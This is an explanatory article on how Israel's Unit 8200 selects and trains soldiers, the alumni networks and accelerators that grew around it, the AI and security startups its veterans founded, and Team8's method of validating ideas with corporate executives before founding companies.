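# Unit 8200 alumni, Tel Aviv's AI startups and the Team8 company-building model

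## How Unit 8200 selects, trains and connects its soldiers

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's main signals intelligence and code-breaking unit. Its soldiers, most of them conscripts between 18 and 21, intercept phone calls, emails and other electronic signals, decrypt and translate them, and pass the results to combat troops, government decision-makers and the other intelligence agencies. They also carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The nearest foreign equivalents are the National Security Agency in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. Both rely mainly on career staff, whereas Unit 8200 replaces about a quarter of its people every year.

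Unit 8200 alumni have founded many of Israel's cybersecurity and AI companies. Nadav Zafrir, a former commander of the unit, co-founded Team8, a Tel Aviv firm that builds such companies from scratch. Cohen and Freilich (2024), in *Israel*, list five main causes of the country's cyber strength: compulsory service, the military's training of cyber experts, cyber education, a national culture of audacity, and close ties between the military, companies, universities and ministries.

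### The unit and its neighbours

Unit 8200 belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate, alongside Unit 9900, which works with imagery, and Unit 504, which runs human sources. *The Israeli Unit 8200* (Cordey, 2019), a study for the university ETH Zurich, is the fullest public account of the unit. Cordey puts its strength at 5,000 to 10,000 people, with 5,000 active at any time, or roughly 80% of the directorate. The military keeps the budget, exact headcount and number of reservists secret, and Cordey took the estimate from two press articles published in 2016 and 2017. Much of the rest of the study also comes from journalism and from interviews with former soldiers, some of whom had a startup to promote, and Cordey warns that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of such material. The study is still the best outline available, though later reporting corrects parts of it.

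The unit's present form dates from the 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise. Afterwards the military gave the unit its current name, more money and the right to pick the best recruits. It also split the unit into small teams, ordered them to find quick technical solutions to the intelligence services' needs, and began to use the unit as an in-house research laboratory.

Talpiot, a small defence programme that often appears in the biographies of Israeli founders, gives selected recruits a science degree and then places them in research and technology posts. Similarly, the military has since the 1950s used the older Academic Reserve, the subject of *The academic reserve* (2019), to send chosen school-leavers to university before an extended term of service. Unit 8200 mostly takes 18-year-olds without a degree and trains them itself.

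Unit 81 is a classified technology unit of military intelligence that builds equipment for field and intelligence use. Cordey treats it as a part of Unit 8200, with about 1,000 soldiers. Ynetnews, in *Haredi women in IDF*, lists the two as separate units, which is probably more accurate, since Cordey relies largely on one magazine article. The distinction affects counts of founders from each unit. Assaf Rappaport, who heads the cloud-security company Wiz, is often listed as an 8200 alumnus but is a veteran of Unit 81, according to Ynetnews' *IDF's Unit 8200 is Silicon Valley's new talent pool*. The two units also compete for people. Shulman (2021), in *Unit 81*, describes an intensive course in offensive cyber techniques that future recruits take some months before enlisting, and reports that its graduates go to several intelligence and technology units, with Unit 81 getting the best of them.

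### From school to the first posting

Unit 8200 starts looking for recruits in high school. Recruiting officers visit schools, and the unit looks at grades and teachers' recommendations. According to Cordey, it also watches two feeder programmes. Gvahim brought programming and robotics into the fourth-grade curriculum of 70 schools, mostly in the wealthier centre of the country. Magshimim teaches coding and hacking after school to teenagers from poorer and more remote areas.

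At 17, prospective conscripts report for a draft day of aptitude, psychological and medical tests. In the system that Cordey described, the military combined the results into a score between 41 and 56, called the Kaba or "quality group" score. For men, half of the score came from a psychometric test similar to the SAT, a third from an interview and the rest from schooling. For women, 60% came from the test and 40% from schooling, and the interview did not count. Unit 8200 usually admitted only candidates at or above the 89th percentile on the psychometric test.

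That part of the account is now out of date. Globes' *Are the Israeli army's technology units elitist?* reported in April 2023, citing army sources, that the military had abolished the quality-group mark, refined the other tests and cut their weight in the final grade. Candidates for technology units, who once had to travel to Tel Aviv, can now take the tests in Beersheba, Tiberias, Jerusalem or Haifa, and in two thirds of cases on a computer at home. The sources gave no new cut-off for Unit 8200.

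Promising candidates then spend another half-day on interviews, simulations and tests. The interviewers are young soldiers from the unit who are choosing their own replacements. They look at mathematics, languages and coding, but also at curiosity, determination, teamwork and how fast a candidate learns. Speed matters because a conscript who needs two years to become useful has only one or two years of service left.

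The unit's selection process screens future founders and employees at no expense to the people who later fund or hire them. An employer who sees the unit on a CV knows that the candidate did very well on tests taken by a large part of their age group. In December 2019 the security company SentinelOne put up a giant recruiting billboard opposite the entrance to the intelligence base at Glilot, north of Tel Aviv. The book chapter *Unit 8200* recounts that the commander wrote to the soldiers that week, calling the billboard cynical and reckless. Ynetnews, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, noted that veterans who used to mention their service discreetly now put it in press releases to win clients. One of them, the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron, jokes with investors about having gone ten minutes without bringing up 8200. Good enough selection would make alumni look impressive even if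 the unit had taught them nothing, which makes it harder to measure what the service itself adds.

### Training, teams and reserve duty

New recruits to Unit 8200 skip most of the usual drill and spend about six months at Glilot in classrooms and in front of screens, for 12 to 18 hours a day. They work in small groups on subjects that range from electronic engineering and coding to Arabic and data mining. The officers in charge are often only a few years older. According to Cordey, they use a method called Planning by Situations, which Mamram, the military's computing centre, developed in the 1980s. Instructors begin with the skills the job demands and build the course around a final exercise that imitates the job. A team might have to write software that decrypts an enemy transmission, then analyse the message and suggest what to do about it, which is closer to making a product for a user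 than most university assignments are.

After training, soldiers join project teams that commanders assemble by skill and experience, with little regard for rank. Other people's lives may depend on the teams' work. Superiors tend to set the problem and the deadline and let soldiers choose the method, and they tolerate mistakes as long as the soldier learns from them.

Between 2012 and 2015 the unit also held ten five-day events much like startup competitions, each with 30 soldiers. They were called SOOB, short for "SIGINT out of the box". Participants chose an idea on the first day, built a prototype over the next two, prepared a presentation on the fourth, and showed the result to intelligence commanders and technology industry leaders on the last. The unit adopted ten of the more than 80 ideas, and Cordey reports that five of those had a major impact.

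Service lasts about four years on average, longer than the compulsory term, which Cordey gives as three years for men and two for women. The high turnover is useful because it makes soldiers design for people they don't know, since most will have left by the time others use what they build. Habits from the unit can also make the return to civilian life awkward, and Cordey mentions alumni who struggled to get used to the norms and hierarchies of ordinary workplaces. This may lead some to found a company instead of joining one, but Cordey gives no figures.

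Unit 8200 keeps its teams apart for secrecy, and neighbouring teams often have no idea what the other is doing. A soldier therefore gets to know a training class and a team or two very well, but hardly anyone else in the unit. This limits the common claim that alumni make good co-founders because they already know each other's ability. Soldiers meet more of the unit through reserve duty. Before the war that began in October 2023, most veterans owed up to three weeks a year until their early forties. In those weeks older alumni worked beside current soldiers, caught up with the newest technology and met people they might later hire.

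The war made reserve duty a burden on young companies as well. Of 16 startups that went through the alumni association's accelerators in 2024, 81% had founders or employees who had served in the reserves since 7 October, according to CTech's *EISP 8200 and 8200 Impact join forces to launch cohort*. The accelerators admit people from outside the unit, so the figure describes Israeli startups in wartime more than 8200 veterans in particular.

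### The alumni association and its accelerators

Former soldiers also meet through the 8200 Alumni Association. According to its *More About us* page, the association dates from 1989 and began with heritage events and unit pride, later adding careers work and a scholarship scheme for veterans in financial difficulty. Membership figures vary with no clear trend. Cordey gave more than 15,000 in 2019, and *8200 Alumni Association's 'The Hybrid' accelerator helps promote Arab-led startups* (Spiro, 2020) gave more than 17,000. Israel Hayom (2021) gave some 18,000, while the association's main accelerator currently advertises a network of 14,000. If 5,000 people serve at once and a quarter leave each year, the unit produces about 1,250 alumni annually, so even the highest figure equals only about 14 years of leavers. Evidently, many alumni never join or the unit used to be much smaller.

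Yulia Bassan, chief executive of the Unit 8200 Alumni Association, described its work in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 Alumni Association uses network to support Israeli start-ups*. The association mentors alumni who are looking for a first job or have lost one, and it wants to match founders with potential chief executives and chief technical officers. In August 2026 it was expecting more than 1,200 people at its annual conference at Tel Aviv University the following month, including representatives of the AI company Decart and the security firms Zenity, Zafran and Dream. About half of those who had registered had more than eight years of professional experience, up from about 30% of the previous year's participants. A separate scheme, Woman2Woman, mentors women from inside and outside the unit's circle. In 2021 the scheme chose some 50 participants from around 1,000 applicants, The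 Jerusalem Post reported.

The association's accelerators offer new companies short programmes of coaching and introductions, and are open to people who never served in the unit. The largest is the Entrepreneurship and Innovation Support Program, or 8200EISP, which started in 2011. Any early-stage Israeli startup may apply. According to 8200EISP's *The Program*, applicants need a full-time team and, typically, a first prototype. Participants get separate mentors for the chief executive and the chief technical officer, workshops, free office space in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv, and access to the alumni network. The programme is a non-profit that relies on sponsors and volunteers. It takes no equity and charges only a symbolic fee, to make sure that founders are serious.

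Those are generous terms, since commercial accelerators commonly take a share of the company. The results look respectable. 8200EISP reports more than 220 startups, $1.6 billion raised, 18 exits (sales or stock-market listings) and over 2,250 jobs. In July 2024 the association's figures were 204 startups, just over $1 billion and 10 exits. The latest figures average about $7 million per startup, but a few large successes may account for much of the money, and many of the other startups may have failed. The programme also picks applicants who look likely to do well, so its contribution can't be judged without figures for similar companies it turned away.

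8200 Impact, founded in 2013, does the same for companies that address social or environmental problems. Through *The Program*, it offers 10 to 12 startups five months of workshops and meetings with entrepreneurs and investors, ending in a showcase. Applicants need not be alumni, and the programme takes no equity or intellectual property. By mid-2024 the programme had supported over 90 companies, which had raised more than $126 million and created over 200 jobs. That spring it ran its joint wartime cohort with 8200EISP, and added a psychologist and help with generative AI tools to the usual mentoring. Roughly a third of the cohort's 16 companies had paying customers.

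The Hybrid had the narrower purpose of supporting Arab founders. The association and a business incubator in Nazareth set it up in 2016, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Innovation program for start-ups in the Arab sector* (2016). Startups needed at least one Arab co-founder. About eight a year received mentoring, workshops and introductions to investors, and Spiro reported that they paid a single commitment fee and nothing for the training. The Hybrid's results are less well documented than those of the other two. Some graduates are named, including GemSight, which makes virtual try-on software for jewellery, but there are no totals for money raised or jobs. The startup directory used for Startupim's *Hybrid · raw details* now lists the programme as inactive.

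### Who gets in

The Hybrid existed because its intended users were missing from the network, and others are missing too. The clearest figures on geography come from *נתוני הערים נחשפים* ("The cities' figures revealed"), an article by Yehoshua and Weiss (2020) in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. They obtained data on the home towns of the unit's soldiers and compared it with each town's share of the population.

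| City | Share of population | Share of the unit's soldiers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramat Hasharon | 0.52% | 1.74% | 3.3 |
| Ra'anana | 0.81% | 2.58% | 3.2 |
| Hod Hasharon | 0.7% | 2.16% | 3.1 |
| Herzliya | 1.08% | 2.24% | 2.1 |
| Rishon LeZion | 2.76% | 4.79% | 1.7 |
| Ramle | 0.83% | 0.37% | 0.4 |
| Sderot | 0.3% | 0.13% | 0.4 |
| Eilat | 0.57% | 0.23% | 0.4 |

The top five are prosperous or middling cities in the Tel Aviv area. Relative to population, Ra'anana sends about eight times as many soldiers to the unit as Eilat, on the Red Sea. The comparison is a little unfair to Ramle, a mixed Jewish-Arab city, because the army does not draft most Arab citizens. Nahariya ranks higher than its location in the far north would suggest. The colonel in charge of the unit's AI centre told the two reporters that the differences had nothing to do with ability, and that children of engineers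 and doctors have support at home and a private tutor when they need one. Another senior officer said that parents now steer children towards the unit from a young age.

The pattern by income is much the same, though the published figures cover all the technology units of the intelligence and computing branches, not Unit 8200 alone. Globes reported that at the end of 2022 the top socioeconomic group made up 4% of the population but 10% of these soldiers, and the next group made up 22% of the population but 37% of the soldiers. The fourth group from the bottom made up 10% of the population but only 3% of the soldiers. Part of the skew comes from who enlists. According to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Recruits From High Socio-Economic Tiers Likelier to Join Combat, Tech Units* (2022), the top four of the ten tiers account for about 40% of Israeli society but 55% of those in uniform. The gap is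 much larger in the technology units, so selection must add to it.

The old quality-group score may be one reason. Zeev Lerer, a sociologist formerly of the military's behavioural sciences department, argues that it measured cultural background more than military promise. It therefore favoured Ashkenazi Jews, whose families came from Europe, over Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa, according to Lerer, who told Globes that the cause was bureaucratic ignorance, not racism or intent. Lerer also thinks selection matters more now, because no earlier kind of military service gave soldiers such an advantage in civilian life.

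Women hold only 14% of advanced technological roles across the military, not just in Unit 8200, according to the Aaron Institute for Economic Policy's *How to Encourage Women to Choose Excellence Tracks Leading to High-Tech?* (2024). The gap opens well before the draft. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Women in High-Tech* (2026), girls made up 48% of those who took the advanced mathematics exam in 2024 but 34.5% of those who took advanced computer science. The Aaron Institute surveyed pupils in accelerated middle-school classes and found no difference between boys and girls in confidence or perceived competence, but 45% of the boys and only 17% of the girls remembered an elementary-school mathematics teacher recommending the class to them. Schools alone can't explain why the female share falls from about a third of advanced computer science examinees to a seventh of advanced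 technological roles in the military.

Most Arab citizens and ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews face an even earlier barrier because they do not serve in the army. The Media Line's *Elite Army Unit Alumni Give Arab Israeli Entrepreneurs Boost in High-Tech* states that Israeli Arabs cannot serve in Unit 8200. Cordey says much the same, but also describes a team of Druze soldiers who followed Lebanese media for the unit until 2007. The Druze are an Arabic-speaking minority whose men Israel conscripts. Some Haredi women now work in Units 8200 and 81 as civilians, in posts of up to three years. Ynetnews reported that the army expected the scheme to include 500 women across all its technology units by the following year.

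The main attempt at a remedy is Magshimim, which began around 2010, while Zafrir commanded the unit. The theory was that the military was good at spotting teenagers who already excelled at computing but often missed those with the potential to. The defence ministry and the Rashi Foundation, a charity, fund it. Cordey puts the number of applicants at more than 2,000 a year. They start with an online quiz of riddles and logic problems. They need no coding experience and can look things up or ask a parent. Those who are accepted take two three-hour classes a week for three years, with about ten hours of homework a week. The Rashi Foundation's *מהפריפריה ליחידות העילית* (2025) ("From the periphery to the elite units") traces the programme's growth from two small classes in Beersheba to thousands of pupils. Magshimim now has an AI track, which the Rashi Foundation says it developed with the military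 and others. Graduates of the track go on towards data and AI posts in the army.

The share of Magshimim graduates who reach the technology units is unclear. A single Globes article puts it at 65% for graduates overall but 35% for the 1,700 who finished in 2022. Even at the lower rate, the programme supplied about 600 soldiers that year. Bridges, a newer and much larger programme, expected 24,000 pupils to finish in 2023.

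The effect has been real but slower in the units than in the army's wider cyber intake. In 2022, 18% of soldiers serving in technology units came from the geographic and social periphery, and military sources hoped for perhaps 30% by the end of 2024. Officials favour a higher figure for the "cyber pool", which is the intake for cyber duties across the whole army before recruits are sorted into elite units. Gaby Portnoy, then head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told Globes that the periphery's share of this pool had risen from 3% to 40% in a decade.

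## AI companies founded by alumni, and how much the unit explains

Press reports and company records tie the founders of at least four current AI companies to Unit 8200. Decart and Enigma build their own AI models, while 7AI and Sentra sell security software.

### Decart, 7AI, Sentra and Enigma

Decart, which has its offices in Tel Aviv, sells three products. DOS is software that makes AI models run faster on a customer's existing chips, and Decart licenses it to cloud providers and AI laboratories. By Decart's own comparison, DOS runs AI agents at over 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per second, against an industry average of about 200. Lucy and Oasis are world models, AI models that simulate a physical environment and respond as it changes. Lucy alters live video, for example to show a shopper wearing a dress that is for sale. Oasis simulates surroundings for robots.

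Decart's two main founders are both veterans of the unit, but their histories are very different. Moshe Shalev, the chief product officer, grew up in a Haredi family in Bnei Brak and enlisted at 23 through a programme for ultra-Orthodox men. CTech's *Inside Decart* (2025) reports that he served in Unit 8200 for 13 years and became right-hand man to its commander, Yossi Sariel. CTech also reported that Sariel has since joined Decart. The 13 years probably include other postings, since Ynet's *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia* reports that Shalev moved between several units first.

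Dean Leitersdorf, the chief executive, began a degree at 17 at the Technion, a technology university in Haifa, and had a doctorate at 23. He told Ynet that he worked in the unit from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. and studied before bed. The Technion credits him with a part in major classified projects in the unit. But he also spent some school years in Palo Alto, and has one brother who founded a venture capital fund and another who runs a software company. Someone with that background might well have founded a company without serving in the army.

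The partnership is harder to imagine without the unit. Shalev went to Leitersdorf with a professional question, and they talked for four hours in a corridor of the base. CTech dates the conversation to shortly after the fighting in Gaza in May 2021; according to a later CTech profile, they met on reserve duty. They registered Decart in September 2023, and a month later the army called both of them up for several months. Despite this, by December they had a customer paying millions of dollars for software that made Nvidia's chips more efficient. Decart released the first version of Oasis as a demonstration in late 2024. It looked like the computer game Minecraft, but the model generated the picture afresh in response to every keystroke. It drew a million users in three days.

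In May 2026 Decart raised $300 million at an estimated valuation of $4 billion, bringing its total funding to more than $450 million, according to CTech's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round*. That August Doan, Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was discussing a $6 billion purchase and wanted Decart's team to join the group that runs its models efficiently. They also named a third founder, Leitersdorf's younger brother Orian, whom most accounts leave out. Anthropic dropped the purchase in September after examining the business and its technology, according to CTech's *Anthropic drops plans to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart*. The reasons given for this are speculative, and one, in Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition*,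 is that Anthropic decided it could develop similar technology itself or buy a similar company for less.

7AI sells AI agents that take over routine security work, such as sorting alerts and searching for known threats. Jewish Business News' *Cybereason Founders Start New Israeli AI Firm Seven AI* identifies the founders, Lior Div and Yonatan Striem-Amit, as 8200 veterans but does not give their roles in the unit. They raised $36 million in a seed round. In December 2025 they raised another $130 million at a valuation of $700 million, according to CRN's *7AI Raises $130M To Boost Agentic-Powered Security Operations*. The company has its headquarters in Boston and a development centre in Israel, according to Globes' *Cybersecurity AI agents co 7 AI raises $130m*.

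Div and Striem-Amit had spent about a decade running another security company, Cybereason. Investors valued it at about $3 billion in July 2021 and about $300 million a year later, CTech reported. Investors considering 7AI could judge the pair on that mixed record, which must have been more informative than their military service before 2012.

Asaf Kochan, who commanded Unit 8200, and Yoav Regev, who headed its cyber department, founded Sentra with Ron Reiter and Yair Cohen. Sentra's software finds and protects sensitive data that businesses keep in the cloud. An investment in November 2026 took the company's total funding above $250 million, according to CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech funding rounds in 2026* (2026). The list also includes a July round for Enigma, whose founders were researchers in the unit. Enigma is developing foundation models for robots, which are large general-purpose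 models that others can adapt to particular machines and tasks.

The even split between model builders and security companies probably overstates the prominence of model building in Israel. Security and business software companies make up much of the 2026 list, and many of the newest companies sell products that monitor or restrain other companies' AI agents.

### Which companies count

Cyera, a data security company, is a possible fifth example. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion, and by September its valuation was more than $12 billion, according to CTech. Globes' *Study*, an article from April 2026, places Cyera's founders in Talpiot, whose graduates can go on to serve in Unit 8200. If the founders did, Talpiot would still have selected and taught them first.

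The same problem affects Wiz, the most valuable of these companies. Google bought the cloud-security company for $32 billion, the largest sale of an Israeli company to date. Lists of 8200 companies often include Wiz, but Globes reported that three of its four founders, Assaf Rappaport, Ami Luttwak and Yinon Costica, came through Talpiot. Rappaport then served in Unit 81, and Shulman counts Wiz among the companies of that unit's veterans. Wiz is so large that including or excluding it can substantially change any unit's total.

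Founders from other units do not always correct investors who assume they served in 8200. Pavel Gurvich served in Unit 81 for 12 years and then co-founded the security company Guardicore. Gurvich told Shulman that 8200 had such good publicity that there was no longer any point in correcting investors, especially foreign ones, and that when they ask about serving there, the answer is simply yes.

Alumni are widely said to have founded more than 1,000 companies. The claim's origin is unclear, and it usually comes without a list of the companies or a rule for deciding which ones qualify. The number is plausible, though. Cordey's estimates imply that about 1,250 people leave the unit each year, or some 31,000 over 25 years. If each of 1,000 companies had two alumni among its founders, and nobody founded more than one, about 6% of those 31,000 would be founders. The percentage would be higher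 if the unit used to be smaller, and lower if many alumni founded several companies. A rate of 6% would not be surprising among people who had passed such demanding tests.

The share of all Israeli cyber and AI founders who served in the unit would be a more useful number, but there seems to be no public count. The top ten companies in CTech's *The 50 most promising Israeli startups* (2025) give a very rough idea. The profiles name the founders of three companies as 8200 veterans: Decart, the cryptocurrency-security company Blockaid, and Agora, which makes software for managing property investments. Blockaid's founders met while serving in the Prime Minister's Office, though. The founders of Buildots met in Talpiot, and those of Quantum Machines took doctorates at the Weizmann Institute. The three founders of Fetcherr, an AI forecasting company, met while taking their children to kindergarten.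 Three out of ten is a lot for one unit, and the true number could be higher because the profiles do not give everyone's military service. But ten companies is a very small sample, and editors and investors chose the list.

Better counts exist for smaller programmes. The newspaper Calcalist traced about 100 veterans who served in Unit 81 between 2003 and 2010 and found they had started 50 companies, which had raised at least $4 billion by early 2021. Shulman writes that even MIT graduates can't match that ratio. However, military censorship forbids publishing how many people left Unit 81 in those years, so readers can't calculate the ratio.

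For Talpiot, founders can be measured as a share of all graduates. Omer Doron and the Stanford professor Ilya Strebulaev gathered information on about 50 years of its graduates, and Globes published their findings in April 2026. About 3% had founded a unicorn, a privately held startup valued at more than $1 billion, compared with 0.6% of graduates of Stanford's MBA programme. About 25% had become entrepreneurs, and a third of those had founded startups that reached valuations above $100 million. Talpiot graduates were behind about 10% of all Israeli unicorns.

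Doron and Strebulaev's study covers Talpiot, not Unit 8200, which takes far more people, and Doron is a Talpiot graduate. The comparison with Stanford is also loose, because an MBA class includes many future consultants and bankers, while Talpiot picks a handful of teenagers for their ability in science. If the study counted every founder, Wiz alone would add three graduates to the total. Doron and Strebulaev also found that about 9% of Talpiot graduates are professors at leading universities. The science degree must have helped, but success in both business and academia suggests that much of the result comes from whom the programme picks.

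### Selection, training and networks

Unit 8200 alumni may become founders because the unit picks people who would have founded companies anyway (selection), teaches them skills that founders need (training), or introduces them to future partners, employees and investors (networks).

An invented example shows why the effects of selection, training and networks are hard to separate. Suppose 5% of alumni found a company, compared with 1% of everyone their age. The unit seems to multiply the chance by five. But suppose the unit also turned away some equally good candidates only because it lacked places, and 4% of them founded companies. Selection would then explain three of the four extra percentage points, and training and networks together would explain the other one.

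The comparison with real people would require the army's records of candidates who narrowly missed a place in Unit 8200. But many of those candidates would have gone to other technology units and learned similar things, so the comparison would measure what Unit 8200 adds over those units, not what technological service adds in general.

The best descriptions of how an alumni network operates concern Unit 81. Rappaport co-founded the security company Adallom before Wiz, and his first employee there was Yevgeny Dibrov, another veteran of the unit. Dibrov later co-founded the security company Armis and hired more veterans. He and Rappaport also invested in each other's companies, Wiz and Armis. Shulman reports that the chairman of the unit's veterans' association is also the managing partner of a venture fund that often backs the association's members. These connections clearly save founders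 time in finding staff and money. It is less clear whether they lead to more or better companies, since people this capable might have found other partners and investors.

*Learning from the Band of Brothers* (Chang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of that difficulty by studying Taiwan, where conscripts drew lots in public, first for the army, navy or air force and then for a particular unit. Would-be founders therefore could not choose to serve together. The study used tax records to follow 349,561 men drafted between 2011 and 2015. The records did not show which men had served together, so the researchers inferred it from employer codes and each man's pay in the draft year, which depended on when he had started. This gave them 1,310 groups averaging 267 men.

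They then found that a man became more likely to start a business once more of his former comrades had done so. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of entrepreneurs in his group, a fairly ordinary difference, raised his own chance by 0.17 to 0.21 percentage points. Only 1.15% of the men had ever started a business, so the relative increase was about 15% to 18%. The effect was absent before service, appeared two years after it and then kept growing. Companies founded by men with more entrepreneurial comrades started out smaller but were more profitable in their first year, so the men had probably learned something useful from each other and not just become more enthusiastic about starting a business.

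The result does not apply straightforwardly to Unit 8200. The effect almost disappeared among men with finance-related degrees. Among graduates of Taiwan's five top universities, the same increase in entrepreneurial comrades instead lowered the chance of starting a business by about 0.33 percentage points. Chang and colleagues suggest that such men may learn less from their comrades' experience or treat it more cautiously. They cite an earlier study in which Harvard MBA students also became less likely to found companies when they had more entrepreneurs around them. Unit 8200's soldiers, who are chosen from the top test scorers, look more like these groups than like the average Taiwanese conscript.

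However, the Taiwanese data cover every kind of registered business, including those that need neither rare skills nor outside investors. A man may also have barely known most of the 267 people in his group. The study is good evidence that military comrades can influence who starts a business, but much weaker evidence about a small circle of engineers who hire and fund each other.

The evidence on training is weaker. Polin and Ehrman surveyed 500 veterans at Israeli colleges and universities for *The Curious Relationship Between Military Service and Entrepreneurial Intentions in Israel* (2020). Former commanders were keener to become entrepreneurs than other veterans, and veterans of technological units were generally keener than veterans of combat units. These results fit the idea that running a team and building technology prepare people to found a company, but selection could also explain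 them, because the army chooses both its commanders and its technologists and may well choose people who already like taking charge.

The survey measured whether veterans wanted to start a company, and many people who want to never do. It also covered only students. Most Unit 81 veterans skip university, according to Shulman, and if the same is true of many founders from Unit 8200, the survey missed some of the most relevant people. Polin and Ehrman also cite earlier research in which former soldiers struggled in civilian jobs because they were not used to acting on their own initiative. Unit 8200 gives its soldiers far more freedom than most armies do, so any benefit may come from that freedom rather than from military service itself.

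### The universities' claim

Israeli universities offer another explanation for the country's AI companies. Omri Geller and Ronen Dar became friends while studying at Tel Aviv University, where professors Meir Feder and Mark Shtaif supervised them. In 2018 they noticed that demand for AI computing power was outrunning supply and founded Run:ai, which makes software for sharing AI chips among many users and now belongs to Nvidia. By 2023 the company had raised $118 million, according to Tel Aviv University's *The Force behind Israel's AI Power* (2023). At the university, the founders went through demanding selection, did advanced technical work and saw each other's ability firsthand, all advantages that people usually credit to Unit 8200.

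Feder, who heads the university's AI centre, says it is no coincidence that all four Israeli startups on a 2023 global ranking of AI companies had alumni of the university among their founders. Feder credits the teaching, the support for entrepreneurs and the quality of the students, which again amounts to training and selection. A university has as much interest in claiming successful founders as a veterans' association does, and the two often claim the same people. For example, the Technion's *Faculty Graduates Lead Calcalist's List Of Promising 2025 Startups* (2025) names Leitersdorf of Decart and Noam Kahan of Agora as Technion graduates, and both also count as 8200 alumni.

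Strebulaev also studied founders' universities, comparing 1,751 American unicorns with similar venture-backed companies that never became unicorns. Tel Aviv University had educated 54 of the unicorns' founders, and the Technion and the Hebrew University 36 each, according to CTech's *Israel's universities produce unicorn founders at one of the highest rates*. Graduates of Ben-Gurion University in Beersheba were 6.6 times as likely to be unicorn founders as venture-backed founders in general. Everyone in the comparison had already founded a venture-backed company, so the figure reflects how well founders do and doesn't show whether a university turns more of its students into founders.

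The Israeli military also stood out in Strebulaev's data as a previous employer of unicorn founders, alongside Google, Meta and Microsoft. CTech gives no breakdown by unit. Most Jewish Israelis serve before university, so many of the same founders probably appear in the results for both the military and the universities, and an Israeli university's high score may partly reflect what its students did in the army.

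## How Team8 builds a company

Most soldiers who leave Unit 8200 have never sold anything to a bank or a retailer, and don't know anyone there who could sign a contract. Team8 tries to make up for this by working in a different order from most startups. It looks for a problem that large companies would pay to solve, then checks the idea with those companies before committing to founding a company.

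### Origins and people

Nadav Zafrir, Israel Grimberg and Liran Grinberg founded Team8 in 2014. Zafrir and Grimberg came from Unit 8200, according to *Why Israeli VC firm Team8 is eyeing growth investing* (Sraders, 2023). Asked about investing in security companies, Zafrir said, "We actually build them" (Hackett, 2016, *AT&T, Accenture, Nokia Invest $23 Million in Cybersecurity Startup-Creator*). He called the firm a "foundry" and planned to launch five companies in five years.

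Much of the early money came from corporations that might also use the products. Cisco and Alcatel-Lucent were among the investors who put in $18 million in 2015. A year later AT&T, Accenture, Nokia, Japan's Mitsui and Singapore's state-owned Temasek added $23 million. Microsoft and Qualcomm then invested an undisclosed sum, and Citigroup joined a programme to help design new startups (Hackett, 2017, *Microsoft and Qualcomm Are Backing This Israeli Security Startup Studio*).

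Some of these backers did more than invest. Team8's first company, Illusive Networks, planted fake data on corporate networks to expose intruders. Team8 quotes Illusive's founder, Ofer Israeli, as saying that Cisco, and later Walmart and Microsoft, became design partners, organisations that help shape and test a product before it goes on sale. A young company would normally struggle to get that much attention from any one of them.

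Zafrir became chief executive of Check Point, a large Israeli security company, in December 2024. Grimberg and Grinberg are still managing partners at Team8. Yuval Shachar is executive chairman, and the other managing partners include Rakefet Russak Aminoach, who used to run the Israeli banking group Leumi.

The remaining ties to Unit 8200 seem to be personal. Grimberg is an alumnus, and in 2023 the chief innovation officer was Bobi Gilburd, a former colonel in the unit, according to SecurityWeek's *The Team8 Foundry Method for Selecting Investable Startups*. Zafrir's reputation used to matter a great deal. Calcalist's *The Gili Ra'anan model*, an investigation from June 2024, describes how Team8 attracted security executives with the chance to meet Zafrir and other well-known figures, such as Yossi Cohen, a former head of the Mossad. Team8 has presumably lost some of that appeal, though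 it raised a larger fund in 2026 than in 2024.

### From research to launch

The foundry depends on the Village, Team8's network of corporate executives who advise on ideas and may become customers. It has about 1,000 members, according to Globes' *Team8 raises $365m* (2026). Many are chief information security officers (CISOs), who are responsible for an organisation's computer security. The Village had around 350 CISOs in 2023.

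*From Insight to Conviction* (Ozer, 2025) gives the most detailed account of Team8's current method. Ozer is a vice-president at Team8, so this is the firm's own view. Team8's researchers and business strategists first study a field while colleagues ask Village members about their priorities, unsolved problems, planned projects and budgets. They condense the answers into a first hypothesis about what is worth building and who would buy it.

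The team then writes a thesis as a slide deck that states the problem and its root cause, outlines a solution, and lists what the team still needs to find out. This could be, for example, who controls the relevant budget, or whether customers would replace an existing product or need additional budget. Sometimes the deck includes mock-ups of a few screens or a rough prototype.

Next, Team8 goes back to the Village for validation calls. It asks executives whether the proposed product would solve their problem, whether they would pay for it and what the first version must do. The team often revises both the problem and the solution in response, so it may go through several rounds. Ozer recommends at least 50 conversations with potential buyers and users. At this stage Team8 also invites some members' organisations to become design partners if the company goes ahead.

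At Milestone 0, Team8 decides whether to build the company. It discusses the evidence with its advisory board and outside experts, and asks what would stop a competitor from copying the product. It can then go ahead, drop the idea, or shelve it until the market changes or the right founders turn up. Unusually, the project may not have a founding team at this point. An ordinary seed investor decides mainly on the strength of the founders, but Team8 can approve a problem to work on before recruiting them.

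After founders join, they and Team8 work through Milestones 1 and 2, which test the solution and the plan for selling it. Design partners and prospective customers also attend the working sessions. At launch, Team8 becomes a co-founder and finances the seed round, the startup's first substantial investment, with millions of dollars. It also helps with hiring, marketing and introductions to customers.

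In an undated and probably older description of the process, Team8 calls the stages Gates 0, 1 and 2. In that version, entrepreneurs in residence drive the work. They are prospective founders who join Team8 before they have a company to run.

The method's main attraction is that a few dozen phone calls cost far less than a year of engineering on a product nobody wants. But it is much easier for an executive to say they would pay for a product than to pay for it. Agreeing to be a design partner is stronger evidence, since it takes up staff time, but it still isn't a purchase. The method also seems better suited to problems that large companies already know they have. It probably would not have led anyone to Decart's Oasis, an AI-generated game world, because no CISO had a budget for such a product.

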